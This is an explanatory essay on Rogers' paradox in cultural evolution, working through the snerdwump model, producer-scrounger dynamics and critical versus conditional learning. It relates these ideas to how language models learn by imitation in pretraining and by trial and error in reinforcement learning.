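# Rogers' paradox and how far AI should rely on imitation or on trial and error

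## What do imitation and trial and error mean for animals, people and AI?

Rogers' paradox is a result in cultural evolution, the study of how behaviour passes between individuals through learning rather than genes. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a small mathematical model to show that imitation that takes little effort can spread through a population and still leave it, on average, no better off than one in which nobody imitates. AI researchers have recently taken an interest in the result because today's AI systems learn first by imitating people and then by trial and error. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for instance, extends the model to people and AI systems that learn from each other.

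Rogers introduces the subject with the example of diet. A rat in a new place has to find out which things are food. It can eat a little of something and wait. If it gets sick, it avoids that food from then on, and if not, it adds the food to its diet. Rats are very good at this, and their willingness to try strange foods has helped them settle much of the world. But a rat that samples everything will sometimes eat poison. A young rat that eats only what an elder eats runs less of that risk, though its diet is narrower because it passes over every food the elder never tried. If the surroundings have changed since the elder formed its habits, the young rat may also copy habits that no longer suit them.

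### Learning for oneself and learning from others

Sampling food is individual learning, which means finding out what works by trying it in the environment, with some effort or risk. Sampling takes time and energy, and it risks poisoning or an encounter with a predator. Eating what the elder eats is social learning, which means adopting a behaviour from others without testing the alternatives oneself. Here, "imitation" and "copying" mean the same thing as social learning, though biologists who study animals in detail draw finer distinctions. Many of them use "imitation" only for a learner that reproduces the actions it saw, and "emulation" for one that picks up only the goal and reaches it in its own way.

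The social learner in Rogers' model has none of these refinements. It is a pure imitator, which means that it copies the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation and never checks whether that behaviour still works. This "cultural parent" may or may not be its biological parent.

People learn both by imitation and by trial and error, and the sensible mixture depends on what there is to learn. Rogers gives two examples from foraging. Which foods are worth collecting can change so quickly that tradition would be a poor guide, so one would expect people to find out for themselves. He points to the Aché of Paraguay, whose choices of what to hunt and gather fitted a model that left out tradition. Hunting techniques, by contrast, may be much easier to learn from an experienced hunter than to work out alone, and they don't go out of date in a season. Rogers offers this reading tentatively,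 since his model is far simpler than any human society. But two quantities in his model, the effort saved by copying and the speed at which the world changes, matter for everything that follows.

Imitation also depends on innovators, without whom there would be nothing useful to copy. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which compares children with AI models, describes imitation as passing on knowledge that others already have, and innovation as producing new knowledge through contact with a changing world. The young rat can copy a safe diet only because an earlier rat risked trying the food.

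### Fitness, and what natural selection does with it

Evolutionary models compare learners by their fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. Fitness rises or falls depending on, for example, whether the individual eats good food or poison. The models measure how well a population is doing by its mean fitness, the average over all its members.

Natural selection does not always raise mean fitness, so a habit of copying can spread without benefiting the population. Some biologists define an adaptation as whatever natural selection produces, which makes any evolved habit of copying adaptive by definition. Rogers uses the word only for the observation that organisms suit their surroundings. In his usage, the capacity for culture is adaptive only if populations with it have higher mean fitness than populations without it.

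The two can differ because selection favors individuals who do better than their contemporaries, and the success of a strategy may depend on how many others use it. This is called frequency dependence. For example, a back road that lets drivers avoid a jam on the main road becomes less useful as more drivers take it.

A food nourishes a rat equally well however many other rats eat it, at least if there is plenty to go round, and Rogers assumes this in his model. But copying becomes less valuable as it becomes more common, because copying an elder works well if the elder tested its food recently, and less well if the elder was copying another elder who was also copying.

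If the drivers keep switching to whichever road is quicker, eventually both roads take equally long and nobody gains by switching. Similarly, an evolutionary equilibrium is a mix of strategies at which no strategy does better than another, so selection stops changing the mix. Animals don't have to choose a strategy for this to happen. Those with the more successful way of learning leave more offspring, who inherit the tendency to learn that way, and the mix shifts until the advantage is gone. Rogers assumes that this genetic change is much slower than the change in learned behaviour, so habits settle long before the ways of acquiring them do. An evolutionary equilibrium need not have the highest mean fitness, just as the equilibrium on the roads need not give drivers the shortest average journey time.

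### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats. All of its skill is stored in a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts.

Training begins with pretraining. The developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous amount of text, and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own web crawling, which covered about March 2013 to May 2026. After pretraining, a model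 can plausibly continue a legal contract, a recipe or a computer program. The tendencies it has at this point, before any training by trial and error, are its pretrained prior.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it by training it on demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour, produced by a person or a stronger model, for it to reproduce. A demonstration might pair a maths problem with a worked solution. This works much like pretraining. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust the model to make each token of the expert's answer more probable, given the question and the part of the answer that came before. An older name for this kind of training is behaviour cloning.

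The expert that a model imitates can be another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Yu and colleagues describe it as a typical source of worked solutions in early efforts to teach models to reason. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were at first the only source of answers good enough to train on. That changed as models improved, since text from a model is far cheaper. OpenAI used both sources for GPT-6 Astra. Experienced professionals helped to create examples of real office work, and the company's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic training data. In Rogers' terms, these earlier models were among Astra's cultural parents from the previous generation.

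In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and those that earn reward become more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token to the last. A check, or verifier, then scores the rollout. A check is anything that shows a learner whether a behaviour worked, such as a test suite, a proof checker or the outcome itself. A rat gets its check by eating the food, but somebody usually has to build one for a language model.

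*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in unusual detail. For each question in maths, programming or logic, the model under training, R1-Zero, wrote sixteen answers. A simple program compared the final result of each maths answer with the known solution, while a compiler and a set of test cases checked the answers to programming problems. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and its answer in their proper places. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward with the group's average and adjusted the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. These checks did not grade the reasoning itself, so any reasoning that led to a right answer earned credit.

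This set-up resembles the rat's in two ways. First, learning takes a lot of work. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, sixteen to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and twice that later on. Second, a learner has to stumble on something good before it can learn from it. If all sixteen answers are equally wrong, they earn the same reward, so none is better than the group's average and the model learns nothing from them.

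DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. That starting point is usually the pretrained model, so the penalty keeps the model close to what it learned by imitation. The constraint was weak for R1-Zero because the penalty was small and DeepSeek reset the starting point to the newest version of the model every 400 steps.

RL against automatic checks became a standard part of training fairly recently. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), described it as that year's major new stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the last stage of training for the language model Mellum 2 was RL, using only tasks that a program could mark as right or wrong.

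### What counts as copying in a machine

*On-Policy vs Off-Policy*, by leerob, suggests telling the stages of training apart by who produced the material the model learns from. In pretraining and fine-tuning, someone else produced it. Such material is plentiful and easy to get, but it reflects other people's situations. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, which are harder to produce but show where that particular model goes wrong.

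The second and probably more important reason to call pretraining and fine-tuning copying is that neither stage checks whether the behaviour works. Training rewards the model only for matching its source, token by token, even if a web page contains a false statement or a demonstration contains a program that crashes. Developers do filter the sources, but the model itself tests nothing. RL adds this check by basing the reward on what the model's own answer achieved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, a description that would also fit an animal exploring its surroundings.

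One common form of RL combines imitation with trial and error. For many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, no program can score the answer. Developers instead ask people to rank several of the model's answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings and score new answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard recipe for learning from human feedback, usually with a KL penalty. The model learns by trial and error from its own attempts, but the reward model that scores them imitates human opinion. For that reason, Verma's practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes training against a learned reward model, which it says teaches taste, from training against a program such as a unit test, which it says teaches judgment.

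In practice, training can alternate between imitation and trial and error. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek began with a few thousand demonstrations and then ran RL. It then had the model generate many answers, fine-tuned it on a mixture that included the good ones, and ran RL again. Training a model on its own selected answers is still imitation, but those answers have already passed a check.

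The comparison with Rogers' learners is loose in places. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, classes pretraining as imitative learning but raises the possibility that it is closer to emulation, and a language model learns from the writing of millions of people rather than from a single cultural parent. Still, the model faces a version of the young rat's choice. When should an AI that has learned easily from others stay close to what it copied, and when should it do the harder work of finding out for itself? And if people and AI systems increasingly copy one another, who will still learn things firsthand?

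## Why does cheap imitation leave a population no better off?

Rogers built his model to settle an argument about sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour, including that of humans, by natural selection. Most people on both sides agreed that natural selection had shaped the human capacity for culture, but they disagreed about what followed from that.

Critics of sociobiology held that biology constrains culture too weakly for models of genetic evolution to explain much about why human behaviour varies. Sociobiologists replied that if the things people learn from each other tended to lower their fitness, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity to learn them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson had named this the argument from natural origins. It implies that human behaviour should tend to raise fitness, whether or not people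 learned it from others. If so, a scientist could predict behaviour by working out what would maximise fitness, without needing to know who copied whom.

Both sides put forward their premise as a general truth about culture or evolution. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even an imaginary one, if it is consistent with how selection works. Rogers therefore invented a species, the snerdwump, gave it a very simple form of culture, and asked how it would evolve under natural selection.

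### Two curves that cross

Snerdwumps live in a changing world, and what they should eat changes with it. Some are individual learners and the rest are pure imitators. We can plot fitness against the share of imitators, from nobody to everybody.

The line for individual learners is flat, because learning costs them the same and helps them the same whatever the others are doing.

The line for imitators slopes downwards because copying loses value as it becomes more common. The first imitator does better than the individual learners if copying takes little enough effort and the world changes slowly enough. At the far end of the graph, where everyone imitates, nobody has looked at the environment for many generations. Imitators do worse than individual learners there, because Rogers assumes that information is worthless once it is old enough.

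Imitators are fitter than individual learners when imitators are rare and less fit when they are common, so at some proportion in between the two are equally fit. That proportion is the evolutionary equilibrium. Because individual learners' fitness doesn't depend on how many others imitate, everybody at the equilibrium is only as fit as they would have been if nobody had ever copied.

The argument makes few other assumptions. The imitators' line can have any shape as long as it keeps falling, so imitators can copy members of the previous generation at random or learn more from some than from others. The argument also holds whether one gene or many incline a snerdwump to copy.

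Rogers's much later lecture slides, *Frequency Dependent Selection* (2013), compare the snerdwumps with two other imaginary populations. In one, some squirrels have sharp claws and rarely fall out of trees. Sharp claws help a squirrel however many others have them, so they spread and mean fitness rises. The other consists of farmers and thieves. Thieves do well when they are rare, so they multiply until they do no better than farmers, by which time mean fitness has fallen.

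Thieves lower a population's mean fitness while imitators leave it unchanged, most likely because an imitator takes nothing away from the animal it copies. A thief leaves the farmer with less grain, but an elder who knows which berries are safe still knows it after ten youngsters have watched her eat. Imitators hurt only one another, by making it more likely that the animal they copy was itself copying. In Rogers' model, this can eliminate the imitators' advantage, but it cannot lower the fitness of individual learners.

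### The full model

The environment has two possible states, each with its own right behaviour. The right behaviour adds b to a snerdwump's baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. A snerdwump that guesses is right half the time, so its average fitness is w. In each generation, the environment is disturbed with probability u. After a disturbance, it is equally likely to be in either state, so half of all disturbances change nothing.

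Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort and risk use up a fraction c of the benefit:

fitness of an individual learner = w + b(1 − c)

An imitator's fitness depends on how many generations ago an individual learner worked out the behaviour it copies. Let p be the share of imitators in the population. With probability 1 − p, the imitator copied an individual learner, and the behaviour is one generation old. With probability p(1 − p), it copied another imitator that had copied an individual learner, and the behaviour is two generations old. In general, the behaviour is t generations old with probability pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p).

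The probability of no disturbance in those t generations is (1 − u)ᵗ, and in that case the behaviour is still right and brings the full benefit b. If there has been a disturbance, the behaviour is no better than a guess, and on average it brings nothing. The expected benefit of copying is therefore b multiplied by this sum:

(1 − p)(1 − u) + p(1 − p)(1 − u)² + p²(1 − p)(1 − u)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by p(1 − u). This makes it a geometric series, and it adds up to (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)). Rogers also lets copying have a cost of its own, which takes a fraction s off the benefit:

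fitness of an imitator = w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With hardly any imitators around, this is close to w + b(1 − s)(1 − u). It falls steadily as p grows, and reaches w, the fitness of a guesser, when everybody copies. Imitation can get started only if (1 − s)(1 − u) is greater than 1 − c, which means that a fresh copy has to be worth more than working things out. If it is, setting the two fitnesses equal and solving for p gives the share of imitators at the evolutionary equilibrium:

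p = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)(c − s))

The share of imitators is higher when copying carries a smaller fitness penalty, when individual learning carries a larger one, and when the world changes more slowly. But the mean fitness at this equilibrium is w + b(1 − c), which depends on neither the penalty for copying nor the rate of change.

### A worked example

Suppose that individual learning uses up half its benefit (c = 0.5) and that a disturbance occurs in one generation in ten (u = 0.1), so that the right behaviour changes about once in twenty generations. Individual learners then have a fitness of w + 0.5b. If copying uses up a fifth of its benefit (s = 0.2), imitators make up 81% of the population at equilibrium. If copying uses up none of it (s = 0), their share rises to 89%. The table shows what else changes. All its figures are calculated from Rogers' formulas, including the last row,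 which describes a population where something other than selection maintains the best possible mix.

| Population | Imitators | Average age of a copied behaviour | Members behaving correctly | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 0% | none copied | 100% | w + 0.5b |
| Equilibrium, s = 0.2 | 81% | 5.4 generations | 85% | w + 0.5b |
| Equilibrium, s = 0 | 89% | 9 generations | 78% | w + 0.5b |
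| Held at the best mix, s = 0 | 61% | 2.6 generations | 93% | w + 0.67b |

When nobody copies, the average benefit is b, but the effort of learning uses up half of it, leaving 0.5b. When copying takes no effort, only 11% of the population learns for itself at equilibrium, so the average effort of learning falls to about 0.06b. But a quarter of the imitators now do the wrong thing, and the average benefit falls to about 0.56b. This again leaves 0.5b, because the loss from these mistakes equals the effort saved on learning.

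The last row shows that copying could have made this population better off. Its mean fitness is the average of the two types' fitnesses, weighted by their shares. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of course notes, computes its curve for the mean the same way. If copying itself carries no fitness penalty, the first imitator has a fitness of w + 0.9b. As imitators spread, mean fitness rises to a peak of w + 0.67b, when they make up 61% of the population.

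But the population can't stay at this peak. Imitators there have fitness w + 0.78b and individual learners still have w + 0.5b, so imitators leave more offspring and keep spreading. Each additional imitator avoids the fitness loss that comes with learning for itself, but it also makes the information other imitators copy a little older. It gets all of the benefit and bears almost none of the harm. By the time imitators reach 89% of the population, this free-riding has eliminated the entire gain.

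Reducing the fitness lost by copying raises the highest mean fitness a population could reach. By the same calculation, the best mix with s = 0.2 is 54% imitators, with a mean of w + 0.58b, compared with w + 0.67b when copying has no fitness penalty. Selection does not bring the population to either mean. The gap between the best mean and the one selection produces is easy to miss in Rogers' graph, where the mean rises only slightly and falls back by the crossing. The rise is small because he drew the graph for a world with a disturbance in 80% of generations, where copied behavior goes out of date almost at once.

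The tutorial *Model 18* gets much the same result by simulating individuals who live, learn and reproduce one by one. It runs a population of 10,000 through 1,000 generations. Individual learners succeed only half the time, and a change in the environment makes every earlier behaviour wrong. Imitators settle at around 80% of the population. Mean fitness fluctuates around that of individual learners, and is often below it, because each change leaves imitators with outdated behaviour and they recover only while the environment is stable. Without environmental change, imitators take over almost completely and mean fitness rises well above that of individual learners.

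Assuming a sufficiently stable world avoids this result, but the assumption is probably not useful. Rogers points out that selection in such a world would favour fixed, inborn behaviour over any kind of learning.

### How well behaviour fits the environment

Rogers still had to answer the sociobiologists, who cared less about mean fitness than about whether they could predict behaviour while ignoring culture. He measured this by the correlation r between what snerdwumps do and what the environment calls for. A model that ignored copying would predict the right behaviour every time, or r = 1. At the equilibrium, the actual value is:

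r = (1 − c) / ((1 − u)(1 − s))

This fraction divides the efficiency of individual learning, which is the share of the possible benefit that an individual learner keeps, by the efficiency of copying. In the worked example, r is 0.69 when copying carries a penalty of 0.2 and 0.56 when it carries none. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that a model without culture could explain, which falls from 48% to 31%.

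The correlation, r, is always above zero, so natural selection constrains what snerdwumps learn from each other. But r is close to zero when copying is far more efficient than individual learning, so the constraint hardly matters, and close to 1 when the two are about equally efficient, so a biologist can safely ignore culture. Rogers concluded that each side of the dispute might be right about some behaviours, though he thought the model was a poor guide to social behaviour, whose success depends on what others do.

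He also worked out how stable the environment would have to be for a population to copy nearly everything and still behave appropriately. The share of imitators and the correlation could both reach 0.9 only if the environment changed no more than once in 162 generations on average, which is nearly 4,700 years for humans.

This makes human success harder to explain, because people copy a great deal and are often well adapted to their surroundings. In *Culture*, Boyd gives the example of Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. The British were well equipped and Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller, so it is hard to believe that the Inuit way of living was no better than what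 a newcomer could work out alone.

### Producers and scroungers

Researchers came to call Rogers' result a paradox because of the contrast between snerdwumps and people, though many of them add that it isn't one. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, write that the result is not inherently paradoxical and only appears to conflict with the role of social learning in human success. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, agree and point out that Rogers never denied that culture raises fitness. He meant to show that reducing the burden of learning cannot be the only reason it does.

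Biologists had already seen the same pattern in animals that feed in groups. Some birds in a flock (producers) find food, while others (scroungers) wait and take a share. Each scrounger gets less food as more of the flock scrounges, so the flock settles at a mix where producers and scroungers do equally well. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, observed this in five groups of wild great tits at a feeding task that the birds learned from each other. Within four weeks, every group had split into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept their roles over three years. Larger and denser groups had proportionally more scroungers. These birds were taking food, which is gone once eaten, so they resemble Rogers' thieves more than his imitators.

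Rendell and colleagues apply the comparison to information, which individual learners produce and imitators scrounge. The result is then unsurprising, since biologists wouldn't expect scroungers to make a flock better fed. In some of their models, where animals copy their neighbours and settle near them, imitation spreads even though it lowers the population's mean fitness.

People free-ride on information too. Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, compare a group's shared knowledge to a public good, which members can use without helping to produce it. They tested the idea by having 300 Japanese students play a game in which a rabbit hid in one of two nests and occasionally moved. Each correct guess over 60 rounds earned 30 yen. In the version closest to Rogers' model, a student could pay 15 yen for a search that gave an imperfect clue. Some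 students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw for free what three of the others had guessed in the previous round. Fewer students paid to search when they could see other people's guesses, and the difference grew as the game went on. The groups also became more alike in how many of their members searched, as expected if they were approaching an equilibrium.

Making discoveries more valuable doesn't by itself keep more people searching. *From information free-riding to information sharing* (Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) models innovators who share everything they find alongside people who only copy. The innovators can spread among the copiers only if they receive a private reward for sharing that exceeds what they give up to innovate. The value of the innovation doesn't affect whether they spread, because the copiers benefit from it too.

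The same remedy would work in theory for the snerdwumps. At the best mix in the worked example, if each imitator gave up about 0.11b and each individual learner received about 0.17b, everybody would have w + 0.67b and nobody would gain by switching strategies. This is also a calculation from Rogers' formula, and snerdwumps have no way of arranging such a transfer. Human institutions sometimes arrange one. Mesoudi and colleagues mention patents and copyright, but note little agreement on how well these work. Innovators can also protect themselves by keeping secrets. Medieval Venice barred its expert glassmakers by law from leaving the city, which protected Venetian profits but also meant that fewer people could build on what the glassmakers knew.

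The comparison with scroungers has limits. *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms* simulates foragers that live in groups and learn what to eat and how to eat it, and does not find that social learning generally leads to information parasitism. In that model, copying opens up new things for the foragers to learn. Mesoudi and colleagues also point out that Rogers' snerdwumps only switch between two behaviours, so they can't accumulate knowledge, and that innovators can't control who copies them.

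Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, go further and treat the paradox as a lesson in what happens when a model's agents are too simple, which seems fair. But they also blame imitation for amplifying errors, as when one nervous wildebeest starts a stampede. That is not the problem in Rogers' model, where individual learners never make mistakes and imitators go wrong only because the information they copy was once true but is now out of date.

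### When copying does raise the mean

Rogers himself listed four things missing from the model that might help to explain why human culture is adaptive:

- Successful individuals are no more likely than others to serve as cultural parents.
- Learners have no bias towards picking up the behaviours that raise fitness.
- Nobody uses individual learning to improve a behaviour they copied, so the value of copied information decays when it might have accumulated.
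- Learners don't choose between copying and individual learning according to how good the available information is.

He left open how much each of them matters. As Kameda and Nakanishi summarise it, Boyd and Richerson found in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that Rogers' conclusion holds as long as the only benefit of copying is that it spares imitators the effort of learning for themselves. Copying can raise the population's mean fitness if it makes individual learning less effortful or more accurate.

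As long as some members of the population learn entirely for themselves, the mean fitness at equilibrium equals theirs, which is the flat line on the graph. Anything that benefits only the imitators raises their curve and moves the crossing to the right, but the crossing stays at the same height. The mean rises only if the flat line does. A forager might raise it by testing a food for itself when the test is quick and safe, and copying its elders when it isn't. Its own learning would then take less time and involve less risk than if it tested everything.

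By this reasoning, the first two items on Rogers' list may help less than they seem to. If snerdwumps copied only their most successful elders, imitators would do better at every point on the graph. But if their curve still dropped below the flat line once nobody was testing anything, the population would end up with more imitators and the same mean. Copying the most successful helps only if it keeps copied behaviour up to date when hardly any individual learners are left. The last two items are different because they change what an individual learner gets for its effort.

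The rabbit game provides some evidence for this. Students who could copy searched less and earned more on average than those who played alone. They did not guess more accurately overall, so the gain came mainly from paying for fewer searches, at 15 yen each. In Rogers' model, such savings should eventually have disappeared. But the students, unlike snerdwumps, could search in one round and copy in the next.

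## Does it help to check what you copy, or to copy only when stuck?

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) extends Rogers' model to learners that can use both kinds of learning, as the students in the rabbit game could. Enquist and colleagues proposed the critical social learner, which copies first and turns to trial and error if the copied behaviour fails. They also considered the conditional social learner, which uses trial and error first and copies only if that fails.

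A critical learner whose printer has jammed copies what a colleague does, and starts pulling out trays only if the paper stays stuck. A conditional learner pulls out the trays first, and copies the colleague only if that fails. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, credit Boyd and Richerson with the first version of critical learning, and Enquist and colleagues with the name.

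Both strategies require the learner to be able to tell whether a behaviour has failed, but not to know what would work instead. For example, someone who has no idea how printers work can still see that the paper is stuck after they try to fix a jam.

### How the two strategies work

Enquist and colleagues kept the outline of Rogers' model but allowed individual learning to fail and copying to be inaccurate. A learner gains one unit of fitness if its behaviour works and nothing if it fails. When the world changes in their model, every old behaviour permanently stops working, whereas half of the disturbances in Rogers' model changed nothing.

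Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, a review of the theory, give the model's formulas. In slightly different letters, suppose that:

- a is the chance that an attempt at individual learning succeeds
- u is the chance that the world changes between one generation and the next
- f is the chance that a learner copies accurately
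- c is the fitness that an attempt costs, and s the fitness that copying costs
- q is the share of the previous generation whose behaviour worked

A copy works if the individual copied was successful, the world has not changed since, and the copy is accurate. The chance of all three is:

x = q(1 − u)f

An individual learner then has a fitness of a − c above the baseline, and a pure imitator has x − s. A critical learner always pays for copying. If the copy fails, which happens with probability 1 − x, it also pays for an attempt:

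fitness of a critical learner = x + (1 − x)a − s − (1 − x)c

A conditional learner always pays for an attempt, and pays for copying only if the attempt fails:

fitness of a conditional learner = a + (1 − a)x − c − (1 − a)s

Either kind of learner goes without a working behaviour only if both its copy and its own attempt fail. The chance of that is (1 − a)(1 − x), whichever comes first. In a population made up entirely of critical learners, or entirely of conditional learners, the share of successful learners therefore settles where q = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − x). Substituting for x and solving gives:

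q = a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − u)f)

### A worked example

Suppose half of all attempts succeed (a = 0.5), the world changes in one generation in ten (u = 0.1) and copying is always accurate (f = 1). An attempt lowers fitness by 0.1 and copying lowers it by 0.02. The formula gives 0.5 / 0.55, so 91% of the population succeeds under either strategy.

Learners who succeed only half the time alone can reach 91% together over several generations. When the world changes, every copy fails, so everybody tries for themselves and half of them succeed. In the next generation, half of the copies work, and half of the learners whose copies failed succeed by trying, which brings the share of successful learners to 75%. The share then rises to 88%, 94% and so on until the next change. The 91% is the average over all generations, including those just after a change.

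The table compares four populations, with all figures calculated from the formulas above.

| Population | Members who succeed | Members who make an attempt | Mean fitness above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual learners only | 50% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Individual learners with 42% pure imitators (equilibrium) | 47% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Conditional learners only | 91% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Critical learners only | 91% | 18% | 0.87 |

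The second row shows Rogers' paradox again. The other two strategies roughly double the mean, and differ from each other only in who uses trial and error. Every conditional learner tries it, even when there is a working behaviour to copy, while only 18% of critical learners do.

Free-riding, which wiped out the snerdwumps' gains, gives no advantage among critical learners. A pure imitator born into their population would have a fitness of 0.80, because most of the behaviours around it work. But it would do better by making an attempt whenever its copy failed, since an attempt lowers fitness by 0.1 and has an even chance of adding 1. A critical learner makes the attempt for its own benefit, and if it succeeds, the next generation also has a useful behaviour to copy. This holds whenever an attempt adds more fitness on average than it uses up, that is, whenever a is greater than c.

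Critical learners also help one another as they spread. The first one to appear among individual learners has a fitness of 0.65, because only half of the behaviours it might copy ever worked. When everyone is a critical learner, their fitness is 0.87. In Rogers' model, by contrast, imitators' fitness falls as they become more common.

The simulation in *Model 18* gives the same result with slightly different costs. Critical learners took over the population, except for a few others that mutation kept introducing. The tutorial suggests that people follow a similar schedule over their lives, with children copying almost compulsively and adolescents and adults experimenting more. That fits the theory, though people may well have other reasons for learning in that order.

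The advantage of critical learning is hard to remove as long as the check is accurate and has no penalty. Individual learners can't invade a population of critical learners if x(1 − a + c) is greater than s. In the worked example, individual learners would catch up only if the penalty for copying rose to 0.49, nearly five times the penalty for an attempt, or if the world changed in more than nine generations out of ten. Enquist and colleagues conclude more generally that critical learning is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, copying has a much larger penalty than trying, or the world is very changeable.

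### Copying from the neighbours

A critical learner saves the cost of an attempt whenever its copy works, and a conditional learner saves the cost of copying whenever its attempt works. Critical learning is therefore better when its average saving (xc) is greater than that of conditional learning (as). In the worked example, these savings are 0.082 and 0.01, and critical learning would remain better unless fewer than one copy in ten worked.

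Copying might fail so often partly because the individual copied lives under different conditions. Rendell and colleagues explored this by simulating 6,400 individuals on a square grid, one to a cell. Each cell has an environmental state that calls for a particular behaviour. The states form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and behaviour suited to a nearby state still brings part of the benefit. In the most spatially structured version, individuals copy one of their eight neighbours, and their offspring take over a neighbouring cell. Rendell and colleagues compared this with a version in which individuals can copy anyone on the grid and offspring can settle anywhere. They ran each setting 20 times for 2,000 rounds.

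The first simulations included only individual learners and pure imitators, in a world where every cell had the same state. When individuals could copy and settle anywhere, the results were close to Rogers'. When they could copy and settle only among their neighbours, imitators often took over almost completely, and mean fitness fell below that of a population made up only of individual learners.

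This happens because the two groups compete at their borders. An imitator next to an individual learner gets fresh information without having to learn it for itself, so it does better than the learner, and its offspring take over the neighbouring cell. Deep inside the imitators' territory, fitness is much lower because they copy outdated behaviour from each other, but no individual learners are nearby to take advantage of that. If a mutation produces one there, its neighbours copy it straight away and do better than it does.

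Where offspring settle matters more than whom they copy. If individuals copied their neighbours but their offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as with no spatial structure. In another version of the model, where an individual's chance of survival depended on its fitness, imitators still spread and the population shrank, in some cases to extinction.

Checking prevents this. In a uniform world where critical and conditional learners could also arise, pure imitators never became more common than mutation alone would make them. Critical learners did about as well as Enquist and colleagues had predicted, whether or not individuals stayed among their neighbours.

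Rendell and colleagues then made the world patchy, so that only about 44% of neighbouring cells shared a state. Conditional learners now won in a much wider range of settings. Critical learners tended to win only when an attempt reduced fitness by about ten times as much as copying did, or more. The main reason is that behaviour copied from a neighbour failed more often, so critical learners more often lost fitness to both kinds of learning.

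The other reason is that a behaviour copied from the next patch may be almost right. A conditional learner that copies it after its own attempt has failed keeps it, while a critical learner rejects it, tries for itself and may end up with something worse. This depends on the simulation's rule that learners must accept the result of their last attempt. A critical learner that could go back to the copy it had rejected would lose less.

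In a few settings, pure imitators beat both of the more careful strategies. This happened when the world had only ten possible states and each attempt carried a large penalty, so almost any behaviour in circulation was good enough and trying to improve on it was not worthwhile. Rendell and colleagues suggest that pottery decoration and rug weaving may be like this, because a beginner would struggle to invent a pleasing pattern but most existing patterns are already pleasing.

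### When the check is unreliable

All the learners so far recognise every failure, which is often hard to do outside a model. A remedy may seem to work because the illness would have passed anyway, and the harm from a bad diet may take years to appear. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* lists such ambiguity about payoffs as a source of uncertainty separate from changes in the world.

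The model of Enquist and colleagues can be extended to show what is at stake. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that a learner mistakes a failure for a success with probability m. A critical learner with a failed copy then makes an attempt only with probability 1 − m, and the share of successful learners becomes:

q = (1 − m)a / (1 − (1 − u)f(1 − (1 − m)a))

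A conditional learner can make the same mistake about its own attempt, in which case it doesn't copy. The table uses the numbers from the worked example, where individual learners succeed 50% of the time and have a fitness of 0.40.

| Failures that learners accept | Critical learners who succeed | Their fitness | Conditional learners who succeed | Their fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.87 | 91% | 0.80 |
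| Half | 77% | 0.73 | 65% | 0.54 |
| Nine in ten | 34% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.42 |
| All | 0% | −0.02 | 50% | 0.40 |

Critical learning works surprisingly well even when the check is mediocre. If learners accept half of their failed copies, 77% of them still succeed. But if they accept nine in ten, only 34% succeed, and they would do better never to copy.

The damage is this large because a learner who accepts a failed copy passes the mistake on to the next generation. After the world changes, learners who miss nine failures in ten start again from a success rate of 5%. They take ten generations to reach 40%, and by then the next change is due.

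Conditional learners are safer than critical learners when the check is unreliable, because they always try for themselves. However many failures they miss, they succeed at least as often as individual learners. In this example, their fitness overtakes that of critical learners once learners miss about 84% of failures.

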